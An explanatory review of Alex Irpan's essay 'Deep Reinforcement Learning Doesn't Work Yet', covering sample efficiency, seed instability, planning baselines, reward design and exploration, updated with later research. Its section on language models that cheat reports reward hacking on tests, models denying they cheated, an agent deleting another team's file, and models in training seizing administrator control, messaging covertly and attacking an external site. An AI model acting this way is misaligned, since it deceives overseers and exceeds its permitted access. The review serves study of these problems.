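# Alex Irpan's "Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet": the argument and how it has held up

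## What did the essay claim, and about what?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After it acts, it receives a number called the reward, and it changes its behaviour to get more reward. Deep reinforcement learning, or deep RL, uses a neural network to choose the actions, which lets the program work from raw data such as the pixels on a screen. Between 2013 and 2017, deep RL produced programs that played Atari video games at human level and beat the best human players at Go, and many people then tried the method on their own problems.

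In February 2018 Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google Brain, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, a long blog post about how attempts to use deep reinforcement learning usually went. It opens with a remark he had first made on Facebook. Whenever someone asks whether reinforcement learning can solve their problem, he tells them it can't, and he adds, "I think this is right at least 70% of the time."

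The claim is narrower than the title. Irpan estimates that when people ask whether reinforcement learning can solve their problem, "no" is the right answer at least 70% of the time. A success like AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, doesn't refute this, because it allows for exceptions. The 70% is a practitioner's rule of thumb, which the essay supports with reasons why "no" is usually the safe answer rather than a count of problems tried and failed.

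### The author and the readers

Irpan wrote as an insider. He had studied computer science at Berkeley, where he did undergraduate research under Pieter Abbeel, a specialist in robot learning, and then joined Google through its AI residency programme, according to his blog biography (Irpan, 2023). In 2024, after eight years in robotics, he moved to the AI safety team at Google DeepMind, formed when Google merged Brain with DeepMind. He said at the time that he moved partly because imitation learning, in which a robot copies demonstrations, had mostly replaced reinforcement learning in robotics. Imitation learning was easier to debug and showed progress sooner. His first argument for working on safety was that it is easy to want one thing and have a system that optimises another, a point that would have fitted into the 2018 essay. In *eleven years*, Irpan (2026) still thinks that model misbehaviour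 "does not feel handled".

Irpan (2018), in *Three Years Later*, reports that the essay ran to 9,426 words and took him 53 hours 20 minutes, from a first draft in August 2017 to the last edits before Valentine's Day. It found an unusually large audience, with 145,502 views six months after publication compared with 3,311 for his next most popular post of that year, though view counts don't measure agreement. Irpan (2019), in *Thoughts on ICLR 2019*, recalls that at the machine-learning conference the following spring, strangers knew him from the blog and friends joked that he should give his affiliation as "Famous Blogger", but few readers had gone on to his other posts or his research.

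### How reinforcement learning works

The learning program, or agent, acts in an environment, which may be a game, a simulator or the real world. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes how this works in a video game. At each step the agent receives the picture on the screen and picks one of the legal joystick actions. It then receives a new picture and a reward equal to the change in the score. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, and training consists of changing that policy.

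In reinforcement learning, the agent's only feedback is a single number, the reward, which may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it. The agent is never shown the right action, whereas in supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, every training example comes with its correct answer.

The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward over time. Researchers usually discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of a point now.

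Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, reaches this goal by keeping an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. After every step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available there. The sum r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) is the target. The term in brackets is the gap between the target and the old estimate, and the step size α sets how much of that gap the update closes.

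Suppose an agent walks down a corridor and gets 10 points at the exit, with every estimate starting at zero, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On the first trip only the last step earns a reward, so its estimate rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the others stay at zero. On the second trip the step before it leads to a step worth 5, so its estimate becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, while the estimate for the last step rises to 7.5. On the third trip the step before those two gets its first value, about 1.01. After many trips the estimates for these three steps settle at 10, 9 and 8.1, counting back from the exit. The agent learns nothing until it first reaches the exit, and after that the reward affects the estimate one step further back on each trip.

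A table of estimates works for a corridor but not for an Atari game, whose screen has 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours, because the agent will almost never see exactly the same history twice. Mnih and colleagues call the table approach "totally impractical" because it estimates each sequence of screens separately and carries nothing over to the others. A neural network replaces the table with a function that has adjustable weights, so that similar screens get similar estimates, including screens the agent has never seen.

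Their program, the deep Q-network (DQN), takes in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one estimate for each legal action. At first it plays only random actions, to find out which ones lead to reward. It then gradually reduces the share of random actions to one in ten, and otherwise plays the action with the highest estimate. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the target in the formula above.

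This is less stable than supervised learning for two reasons, both of which recur in Irpan's complaints. The target includes the network's own estimates, so it moves as the network changes. The agent also produces its own training data. Mnih and colleagues point out that if the network currently rates moving left highest, its next training samples will come mostly from the left side of the screen, and this feedback can trap it in a poor strategy or make its estimates diverge. They addressed this with experience replay, which stores the last million frames of play and trains the network on random samples of them.

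DQN worked well enough to start a field. With the same network design and settings, it beat all earlier approaches on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three. By 2015 DeepMind had extended it to 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that it outdid earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of them and passed 75% of a professional player's level on more than half. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the brick wall so that the ball would bounce behind it. Although the same design worked across games, a network trained on one game could not play another well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

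### Atari and the simulated robots

Most of the essay's evidence comes from Atari games and a set of tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the agent controls a simple robot by applying forces. The agent usually observes the position and velocity of each joint, so it doesn't have to interpret images. HalfCheetah, for example, is a two-legged robot that can move only forwards or backwards in a vertical plane, and its reward is its speed. Reacher is a two-segment arm that must bring its tip to a target. Its reward depends on the tip's distance from the target, with a small penalty for effort.

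These are shaped rewards, which increase as the agent gets closer to what the designer wants. A sparse reward is given only at the goal, such as the exit in the corridor. In Irpan's example of a boat race, a sparse reward would be 1 point for finishing under a given time and nothing otherwise, while the game's actual scoring also gives points for checkpoints and power-ups.

DQN is a model-free method, so it learns from experience alone, without building a model of how the game works. A model-based method plans by using a model of the environment, given or learned, to predict an action's results before taking it. Irpan treats the two as ends of a continuum of how much an algorithm may assume about its environment. At the model-free end, an algorithm has only information about what gave a reward and what didn't. It can in principle run on any problem, but it has to discover facts that a programmer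 could have written in.

Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as α, γ and the share of random actions. The random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, including the network's starting weights, so when two runs differ only in their seed, any difference in their results is due to chance.

Both test beds favor deep RL. An Atari emulator can generate as much play as the available compute allows, and everyone agrees that the score is the goal. A simulator tracks the position of every joint and object, so a reward is easy to compute. Most people who came to Irpan with a problem presumably had neither advantage, so difficulty in these settings is stronger evidence against deep RL than difficulty on a factory floor would be. But the tests were harsh in one respect, because DQN started from random weights, with no prior knowledge.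 A person learns Breakout quickly, as Kumaran and Hassabis observe, because that person already knows how a ball bounces off a wall. The inference from "hard in Atari" to "hard for your problem" is therefore safest for agents that start from scratch, as most deep RL agents did in 2018.

### What the essay set out to criticise

Before making his case, Irpan limits it to the empirical behaviour of deep RL, meaning what happens when people run it. He isn't criticising reinforcement learning in general, although he uses the two names interchangeably out of habit. He isn't confident that his complaints apply to smaller problems, where a table or a linear formula can replace the neural network. He wanted to answer hype about large, complex environments, which do need the network.

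He also says that he usually cites papers for their failures and leaves out their successes, that he likes these papers all the same, and that he draws mostly on work from Berkeley, Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI because he knows it best. He is frank about how he chose his examples, but the sample is biased. It can show that failures happen, even to capable teams with plenty of computing power, but not how often. For the claim that they usually happen, the reader has to rely on Irpan's experience and on his remark that researchers get negative results most of the time but seldom publish them, because positive results make better stories.

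The essay moves from pessimism to optimism, and Irpan asks people to read to the end before they reply. It describes deep RL's failures, then the cases where it had worked and what they had in common, then some ways it might improve. Irpan means the "yet" in the title. "If I didn't believe in reinforcement learning, I wouldn't be working on it," he writes. He wanted more research and more people in the field, and he wanted newcomers to know what they were getting into. He listed the problems because researchers kept rediscovering them one by one, and he thought progress would be easier once they agreed on what the problems were. He ends by saying that he will still answer no when people ask whether RL can solve their problem, but will also tell them to ask again in a few years.

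### The six complaints

The essay makes six complaints about deep reinforcement learning under seven headings. Two of the headings belong together, because Irpan says that needing a reward function wouldn't be a big problem if good reward functions weren't so hard to write.

1. Deep RL needs an enormous amount of experience, far more than a person needs to learn the same game.
2. If only the final performance matters, other methods often do better, such as planning with a simulator or classical robot control.
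3. Someone has to write a reward function that captures exactly what they want and that an agent can still learn from, and this is difficult.
4. Even with a good reward, training can get stuck in a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves although a very different one would earn more.
5. Even a policy that scores well may have fitted itself to the quirks of its one environment, and then it does badly anywhere else.
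6. Even leaving that aside, results are unstable, so that the same code with the same hyperparameters can succeed under one seed and fail under another.

Irpan repeats "even" to grant that one problem has gone away before showing that the next remains, but the six problems are connected. The obvious answer to the first complaint is to train in a simulator, where experience is easy to generate. But a simulator is a model of the environment, and anyone who has one can plan with it directly, which is the second complaint. The third complaint involves a tradeoff between two kinds of reward. A sparse reward is hard to misinterpret, but the agent may never receive it. Shaping the reward gives the agent something to learn from, but also something to exploit.

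The fourth and sixth problems both arise because the agent gathers its own data. Irpan theorizes that a policy that happens on good examples early will improve quickly, while one that doesn't will become more and more confident that any deviation will fail. Which of these happens in a given run depends on luck. If he is right, the six problems are not independent, and giving the agent a better start could ease several at once.

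These problems also make each other worse. A researcher who can't trust a single run has to repeat it under several seeds, then repeat the whole set for every hyperparameter setting worth trying, and each of those runs is already slow.

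## Why was training so costly and unreliable, and why did other methods often win?

Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and Irpan asks his readers to guess how many frames an agent needs before it plays as well as a person. His answer comes from Rainbow DQN, a 2017 program from DeepMind that combined several improvements to DQN. The developers trained a separate network on each of 57 games and put the results on a common scale:

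human-normalised score = (agent's score − random play) / (human score − random play)

On this scale, random play scores 0% and the human reference player scores 100%. Rainbow's median over the 57 games passed 100% after about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, while most people pick up an Atari game within a few minutes. The previous record holder needed 70 million frames, and the original DQN had not reached 100% after 200 million, or about 39 days of continuous play.

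Simulated robots also needed a lot of training. MuJoCo tasks took between 10^5 and 10^7 steps to learn, even without images to interpret. DeepMind's "parkour" agents, simulated bodies that learned to run over obstacles, trained on 64 workers for more than 100 hours. Irpan estimates this at 6,400 CPU hours, assuming each worker was one CPU.

Irpan also accepts that sample efficiency can be ignored where experience is easy to generate, as in games, but he thinks most real-world settings are different. Its importance therefore depends on how much time and labor each step takes. A fast simulator can run a million steps quickly, while a robot arm that takes 20 actions a second needs about 14 hours, and somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt.

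### Atari in two hours

Atari agents need far less play than they did in 2018. Researchers now usually measure sample efficiency on the Atari 100K benchmark, which gives an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the budget is 400,000 frames per game, or 1.85 hours of play, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). SimPLe, an early agent on this benchmark, had a median human-normalized score of 0.144. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a median of 1.09 for EfficientZero. That agent used about a forty-fifth of Rainbow's 18 million frames.

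EfficientZero learns a model of the game and plans with it. One network turns the screen into a compact list of numbers, called the state, and another predicts the next state and reward for any action. Two hours of play contain too few rewards to train such a model, so Ye and colleagues also trained it to make its predicted state match the state computed from the actual next screen. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step, in addition to the single number from the reward.

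They made two other changes. The program predicts the sum of the rewards over several steps instead of each reward. In Pong, for example, it is hard to predict in which frame the ball will get past a motionless paddle, but easy to predict that it will. The program also uses the current model to recalculate the value of old experience collected by earlier, worse policies. In 2018 Irpan hoped that learned models would reduce the amount of experience needed, but he thought that models of images were usually too hard to learn, which is no longer true for these games.

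*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the median to 1.286 and the mean to 2.428, but its results varied widely between games. The agent beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, and its normalised score in Breakout was about 14. But in Seaquest it scored 1,974 points, against the human score of 42,055, and in Freeway it scored no points.

Model-free agents have come close without planning. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five copies of BBF, a large model-free agent, together and averaged their estimates. This raised the average score over the middle half of all runs from 0.84 to 0.96, but took about eight times as much computation. A single network about as large as the five combined scored 0.72.

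These agents need less play but more computation. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports that, on a single graphics card, DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game, needs 4 to 4.5 hours per game, while DIAMOND, which generates its imagined frames with a diffusion model, needs 145 to 150. The extra computation is worthwhile for someone training a slow, fragile robot, but not for someone who has a fast simulator.

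The comparison with 2018 should also be discounted somewhat, because it uses 26 games rather than Rainbow's 57 and leaves out those that need advanced exploration. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that the benchmark's creators favoured games on which their own program or Rainbow did well. Korkmaz also found that later papers had left the dueling network, a simple 2016 design, out of their comparisons. One method built on it had reported an 82% gain over a variant of Rainbow, but its gain over the dueling network was 11%. Weak comparisons therefore inflated some of the reported progress, but they can't account for most of it, since the dueling network's median score was only 0.23.

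Long training is still normal on harder games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses 200 million frames per game, as many as DQN did.

Even so, Irpan's contrast with human learners has partly reversed. According to an explanatory essay, *EfficientZero*, the human reference players also had about two hours of practice, and they already had years of experience of the world. The EfficientZero system started from random weights and still beat them on the median game.

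The record on simulated robots is similar. Wang and colleagues get good control from 50,000 to 200,000 interactions, near the bottom of Irpan's range. Yet the runs in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) last 1 million steps for SAC and 10 million for PPO, two standard algorithms. Runs in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark built on a fast simulator, last 500 million. Researchers still use a great deal of experience when it is easy to generate, as we would expect from Irpan's counterpoint.

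### When the same code fails

When Irpan joined Google Brain, he reimplemented a published algorithm, the Normalized Advantage Function. He expected this to take two or three weeks, but it took six because of several software bugs that were hard to find.

His example is Pendulum, one of the simplest continuous control tasks. The agent receives three numbers and outputs one, the torque, and the reward rises steadily as the pendulum approaches the vertical. After fixing every bug, he ran the program ten times, changing only the random seed, and three runs failed. "A 30% failure rate counts as working," he writes. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate (anything from about 7% to 65% would fit), but he also points to a published plot for VIME, an exploration method. In that plot, the 25th percentile of ten runs on HalfCheetah was close to zero reward, so about a quarter of the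 runs were failing.

A little arithmetic shows what this does to debugging. Suppose the odds that new code contains a bug are even, that buggy code always fails, and that correct code fails 30% of the time. After one failed run:

P(bug | failure) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.77

The failed run raises the programmer's estimate of the probability of a bug from 50% to 77%, which is hardly enough to justify a week of searching for it. In supervised learning, where correct code might fail only 1% of the time, the same failure would raise the probability to 99%. In reinforcement learning, two more failures under new seeds raise it to 97%, so repeating the run can rule out bad luck, but it can't distinguish a bug from badly chosen hyperparameters, because both may fail under every seed.

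Testing one idea also requires many runs. If each run takes 1 million steps, trying 20 combinations of hyperparameters with 5 seeds each takes 100 million steps, which the robot arm above would need 58 days to perform.

Irpan quotes a comment by Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, who had recently spent about six weeks getting a basic algorithm to work half of the time. Karpathy wrote that supervised learning "wants to work" whereas RL "must be forced to work", and he too said that well-tuned code produced bad policies 30% of the time. He thought better network designs would help little, because RL lacked information about which actions had earned the reward.

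Irpan cites systematic evidence from *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), by Henderson, Islam and colleagues. They ran TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed so much that a standard test gave p = 0.0016. Irpan rightly adds that this takes "careful selection", since ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. The experiment therefore shows that averaging five seeds can give misleading results, but not how often this happens.

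Other details mattered as much as luck. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same hyperparameters and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. With PPO, switching from a small network to a larger one lowered the return from 2,201 to −1,180. Multiplying every reward by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, but when they did this with the DDPG algorithm, multipliers below 0.01 stopped the agent from learning.

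### Seeds and settings since then

Reporting has improved. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. According to *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), 5 to 20 seeds is now standard practice, although reproducibility "remains a significant concern". Feigenbaum and colleagues, for instance, ran five seeds per game and gave confidence intervals.

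Results still vary between random seeds. *RE-SAC* (2026) reports a March 2026 experiment on a simulated four-legged robot in which the same settings gave returns above 20,000 under some seeds and near zero under others. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* covers 59 control tasks with 100 seeds each. Some of its performance distributions have two separate peaks, and in those cases few runs perform near the average.

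Results from a few runs can also look more certain than they are. In *CRAX*, three seeds weren't enough to determine which method was best. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree closely, but the next 17 contradicted them. Language models have the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that establishing a two-point gain from reinforcement learning takes about 99 seeds for each method compared.

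Results also depend heavily on hyperparameters. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, trained 20 agents per setting and found that changing a single PPO hyperparameter gave drastically different results. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) used nearly a million GPU-hours to study agents that learn from fixed datasets, and found that careful tuning often changed which algorithm performed best.

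The agents that Omi and colleagues trained collected no data, yet their results still depended heavily on hyperparameters. Irpan's theory that instability arises because agents collect their own data may well explain the effect of seeds, but sensitivity to hyperparameters must have some further cause.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) still call the training of deep Q-learning "notoriously unstable" in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, and they trace one cause to the update rule. When an action earns a reward, the network raises its estimate for that action. Because the network treats similar screens alike, its estimate for the same action on the next screen also rises. The maximum in the Q-learning target then tends to select that action again, which raises the first estimate further. If the agent keeps replaying one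 such moment with reward r, the estimate can climb towards r / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 100, regardless of the action's true value.

### Planning with a model

Solving a practical problem may not require reinforcement learning, and Irpan gives two examples where planning did better or about as well. The first is model predictive control. At every moment, the controller simulates what will happen from the current situation and adjusts a short sequence of actions until the predicted outcome is good. It performs only the first action, observes the result and plans again. In 2012, Yuval Tassa and colleagues controlled MuJoCo robots this way in nearly real time, without any prior training. Irpan thought the movements compared well with those of the parkour agents.

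His second example is Monte Carlo tree search, which Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues compared with DQN on Atari in 2014. The search uses the game emulator to try out possible futures, which branch like a tree, and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. In the version that EfficientZero uses, slightly simplified, it next tries the action with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

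Q is the action's average result so far, P is a network's prior estimate of how promising it is, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries and c is a constant. Suppose c = 1 and two actions each have P = 0.5. The first has averaged 0.6 over 85 tries and the second 0.4 over 15. Their totals are 0.66 and 0.71, so the search tries the second one next, in case its average over 15 tries is too low. The standard version, which Guo and colleagues ran, easily beat DQN. It has no network and so no P, but it also balances choosing actions with good results against trying those it has tried less often.

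Irpan says neither comparison is fair, because both planners could use a perfect model, the simulator or emulator itself, while the trained agents had to act without looking ahead. He thinks the comparisons matter anyway because "sometimes you just want the thing to work." His rule of thumb is that, with rare exceptions, an algorithm built for a particular problem is faster and better than reinforcement learning.

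This is good advice mainly for people who will still have an accurate, fast simulator when the system is in use. A planner has to search with the simulator at every step, whereas a trained policy needs it only during training and then picks each action with one pass through a network. That is one answer to Irpan's question of why anyone would bother to train a policy.

Since then, researchers have largely combined the two approaches. EfficientZero uses tree search over a learned model, and TD-MPC2 applies model predictive control to one. Wang and colleagues compared TD-MPC2 with EfficientZero V2 on 20 simulated control tasks where the agent observes the joints directly. The average scores were close, at 741 and 723, but TD-MPC2 predicted 9,216 states for each plan and EfficientZero V2 only 32. Reinforcement learning now has much of the advantage that Irpan credited to planners, without anyone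 having to supply a simulator. The remaining weakness is that errors in a learned model build up as it predicts further ahead.

### Robots

Irpan's third example was Boston Dynamics. People who saw videos of its robots often assumed that the company had used reinforcement learning, and he had to correct them. The company's research papers described classical control, in which engineers write down the equations of the robot's motion, simplify them around a planned movement, and calculate the best correction for any small deviation. Other routines find forces that respect physical limits. This is also planning with a model, but one that people wrote by hand.

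This example is now out of date. Boston Dynamics has since added reinforcement learning to the walking controller of its four-legged robot, Spot, and in 2025 it announced a joint project to use the method on its humanoid, Atlas. Reinforcement learning suits walking because a simulator can easily simulate the falls that happen during training.

Irpan wrote in 2024 that reinforcement learning had once dominated his own field, robot learning, because it gave the highest success rates, but that imitation learning had since largely displaced it. He still preferred reinforcement learning to the other two main approaches, imitation learning and control theory, because it is general and could in principle surpass people. But "exceeding human ability is not the current bottleneck of robot learning," he wrote. As long as robots are worse than the people demonstrating the task, copying those people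 is the easier way to improve.

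## Why did trained agents so often do the wrong thing?

A trained agent can go wrong because its reward encourages behaviour the designer didn't want. It can also get stuck in a poor behaviour even when the reward is fine, or learn a behaviour that works only in the environment where it trained. Irpan treats these as separate problems. They need different remedies, since rewriting the reward won't help an agent that never finds the good behaviour.

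### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

Irpan's boat race shows why it is hard to write a reward that matches the goal exactly and that an agent can learn from. If the agent starts by steering at random and earns a point only for finishing in good time, almost every attempt earns zero, so the scores don't distinguish good steering from bad. Rewarding smaller achievements along the way solves this, but it also lets the agent earn points without finishing in good time.

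OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The team assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players. Irpan admits that the post annoyed him when it came out, because he thought it obvious that a badly specified reward leads to odd behaviour. When he later looked for an example for his own essay, he found none more compelling.

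There is a way to shape a reward without changing which policy is best. DeepMind (2020) notes that shaping is safe in this respect if it is "potential-based". The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the quantity

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose Φ is 10 points for every tenth of the course behind the boat, and ignore discounting. Moving from the third tenth to the fourth earns 10 points, and drifting back costs 10, so a full circle earns nothing. The targets in CoastRunners paid on every lap and charged nothing for going back. But this method requires a measure of progress, which is often the very thing that the designer lacks, and it can't repair an underlying reward that was wrong to begin with.

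In another of Irpan's examples, from a 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues, a robot arm had to pick up a red Lego block and stack it on a blue one. For the lifting stage, the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. One policy learned to tip the block over, which also raises that face. The researchers eventually got the arm to stack the blocks, but Irpan guesses from the reward's many terms and coefficients that designing it took "a lot" of time. He has struggled with reward design himself and never felt that he learned anything from it.

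The summariser's reward had no shaping. Researchers at Salesforce trained a program to summarise news articles and measured its quality with ROUGE, an automatic score for how much a summary's wording overlaps with one a person wrote. Ordinary supervised training can't optimise ROUGE directly, because the score doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights, but reinforcement learning can. The resulting model got the highest ROUGE score but wrote fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And." Salesforce chose a different model. ROUGE had been a reasonable measure of summaries written for readers, but it stopped being reliable once a program was trained to maximise it.

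Irpan also repeats several stories he heard from other researchers. A simulated arm that was supposed to reach a point above a table slammed the table so hard that it knocked the table over, which moved the target point near the arm. A simulated hand that was supposed to hammer in a nail punched the nail in instead. After the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it. Irpan says that these accounts are secondhand and that he had seen no videos of them.

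Another of these anecdotes repays some arithmetic. A coworker was teaching an agent to navigate a room, and the episode ended without any penalty if the agent walked out of bounds. It learned to leave at once. To see why, take some invented numbers: 10 points for reaching the target, and minus 1 for every collision. A beginner wanders about, collides eight times and reaches the target once in 20 attempts, so it can expect

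0.05 × 10 − 8 × 1 = −7.5

Leaving immediately earns 0, so it is the best policy the agent has found. If the agent collides eight times per attempt, staying is worthwhile only if it reaches the target more than 80% of the time. A skilled agent that collided only once would earn 9, but this agent stops practising long before it becomes that skilled. In a room so cluttered that even the best route involves 12 collisions, crossing earns −2, so leaving is the best possible policy. A 20-point penalty for leaving would fix the problem in both rooms.

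### Language models that cheat

Reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend, is now a routine problem with language models. Developers often train them on coding tasks where the reward depends on an automatic test, and a program can pass a test without doing the job. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey, repeats in this setting Irpan's warning about shaping, that every component a designer adds to the reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

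The ROUGE story has a close modern counterpart in rubric-based training, where a grader scores a model's answers against a list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes runs in which the grader's score kept rising after a certain training step while a cleaner measure of quality levelled off or fell. The affected models also did worse than cleanly trained ones on benchmarks for the skill they were trained on. But some of them hardly declined on general benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those could have missed the damage.

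Most of the other measurements are of finished models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects many of them for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of danger from advanced AI. In a 2025 test by METR, which evaluates leading models, a model hacked the reward in 80% of attempts. Asking it not to cheat left the rate at 80%, and asking it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended raised the rate to 95%. In June 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an auditor model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a software benchmark. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from looking up a known answer. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated,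 and that most would not admit it when asked.

Other tests give much lower rates. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both released in November 2026. The highest rate Faisal reports is 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

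So either cheating is not an unavoidable result of reinforcement learning, or some developers have found ways to suppress most of it. The low figures call for some caution, because a benchmark study that Rogero cites found that models that behave well on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Two of the studies in that review found that they generally do, though each found an exception in a different company's models, and another study found the opposite.

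In 2018, Irpan was already tired of stories about paperclip optimisers, the thought experiment in which a superhuman AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything else into them. He complained that such stories invent a superhuman system to make their point when "present-day examples happen all the time." More examples have been reported since. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents, although only 217 are labelled as reward hacking, and neither the reports nor the labels have been verified.

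One recent example is also much closer to the stories Irpan disliked. For over two months in 2026, Rogero writes, OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. The company noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It patched the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given. Irpan was right that we don't need a hypothetical superintelligence to show that rewards go wrong. But the paperclip story is about how much harm a capable system could do, and boats going in circles were weak evidence about that.

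### Stuck on its back

In Irpan's experience as of 2018, agents failed much more often by getting stuck in a poor local optimum than by reward hacking. He called reward hacking "the exception" and used the term only for clever solutions that get more reward than the intended one.

One of Irpan's favourite videos shows a HalfCheetah, the simulated robot rewarded for its speed, moving along on its back. His best guess is that the robot, while acting at random, found that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, and did it often enough that it became a habit. The robot then found that one burst of force would turn the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more reward, and this became a habit too. Once it kept landing on its back, learning to push itself along from there was probably easier than learning to get up and run.

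An example with invented numbers shows why the robot keeps sliding. Suppose sliding earns 3 points a step and good running would earn 8, but getting up takes 30 steps that earn nothing, and a beginner's stumbling earns 1. The robot gives up 90 points to get up, and then earns 1 point a step instead of 3. Every small departure from sliding lowers the reward, and running earns more only after a lot of practice that earns less than sliding.

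The simulated arm in the Reacher task failed in a simpler way. In one of Irpan's runs, the network's random starting weights produced extreme outputs, so the arm applied nearly the maximum force at each joint and spun very fast. To stop the spinning, the agent would have needed several exploratory actions in a row. If an agent acts at random one time in ten, as DQN did late in its training, the chance of five random actions in a row is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, and those five would also have to be the right ones. Reacher agents explore by adding noise to their actions instead, but they face the same difficulty.

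We can tell these failures from the boat race by asking whether a perfect optimiser of the reward would do the same thing. It would circle in the lagoon, but it would not slide on its back, since running earns more. By this test, Irpan's distinction is less clear than he suggests. The Lego arm presumably earned more for stacking the block than for tipping it over, so tipping it was also a local optimum, created by a badly chosen shaping term. The agent that left the room could be either kind of failure, depending on how cluttered the room was.

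The underlying problem is balancing exploration (trying actions whose results are uncertain) with exploitation (repeating what has worked). An agent collects its own data, so if it explores too much, the data is useless and it learns nothing. If it exploits too much, it settles into behavior it found early by chance. Researchers had proposed many remedies, several of them in the 1980s or earlier. For example, a count-based method adds a bonus that shrinks each time the agent returns to a situation, such as β / √n after n visits. Curiosity methods reward the agent for reaching situations it predicts badly.

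Irpan found these ideas appealing, but as far as he knew none of them worked consistently in every environment, and he doubted that anyone would soon find one that did. He gives no formal argument beyond the long record of clever people failing. He repeats a story that Allied scientists in the Second World War found the problem so intractable that someone proposed dropping it on Germany to waste German scientists' time too. One reason to share his doubt is that an exploration bonus is itself a shaped reward, and it helps only where novelty leads towards the goal. An agent rewarded for surprise will do well in a maze, but it may get permanently stuck in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the static.

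His doubt has held up in games. The two-hour Atari benchmark leaves out the games that need advanced exploration, so rapid progress on it is poor evidence that exploration has become easier. EfficientZero V2 still scored zero in Freeway, which the benchmark includes and where the player scores only by getting a chicken all the way across a busy road.

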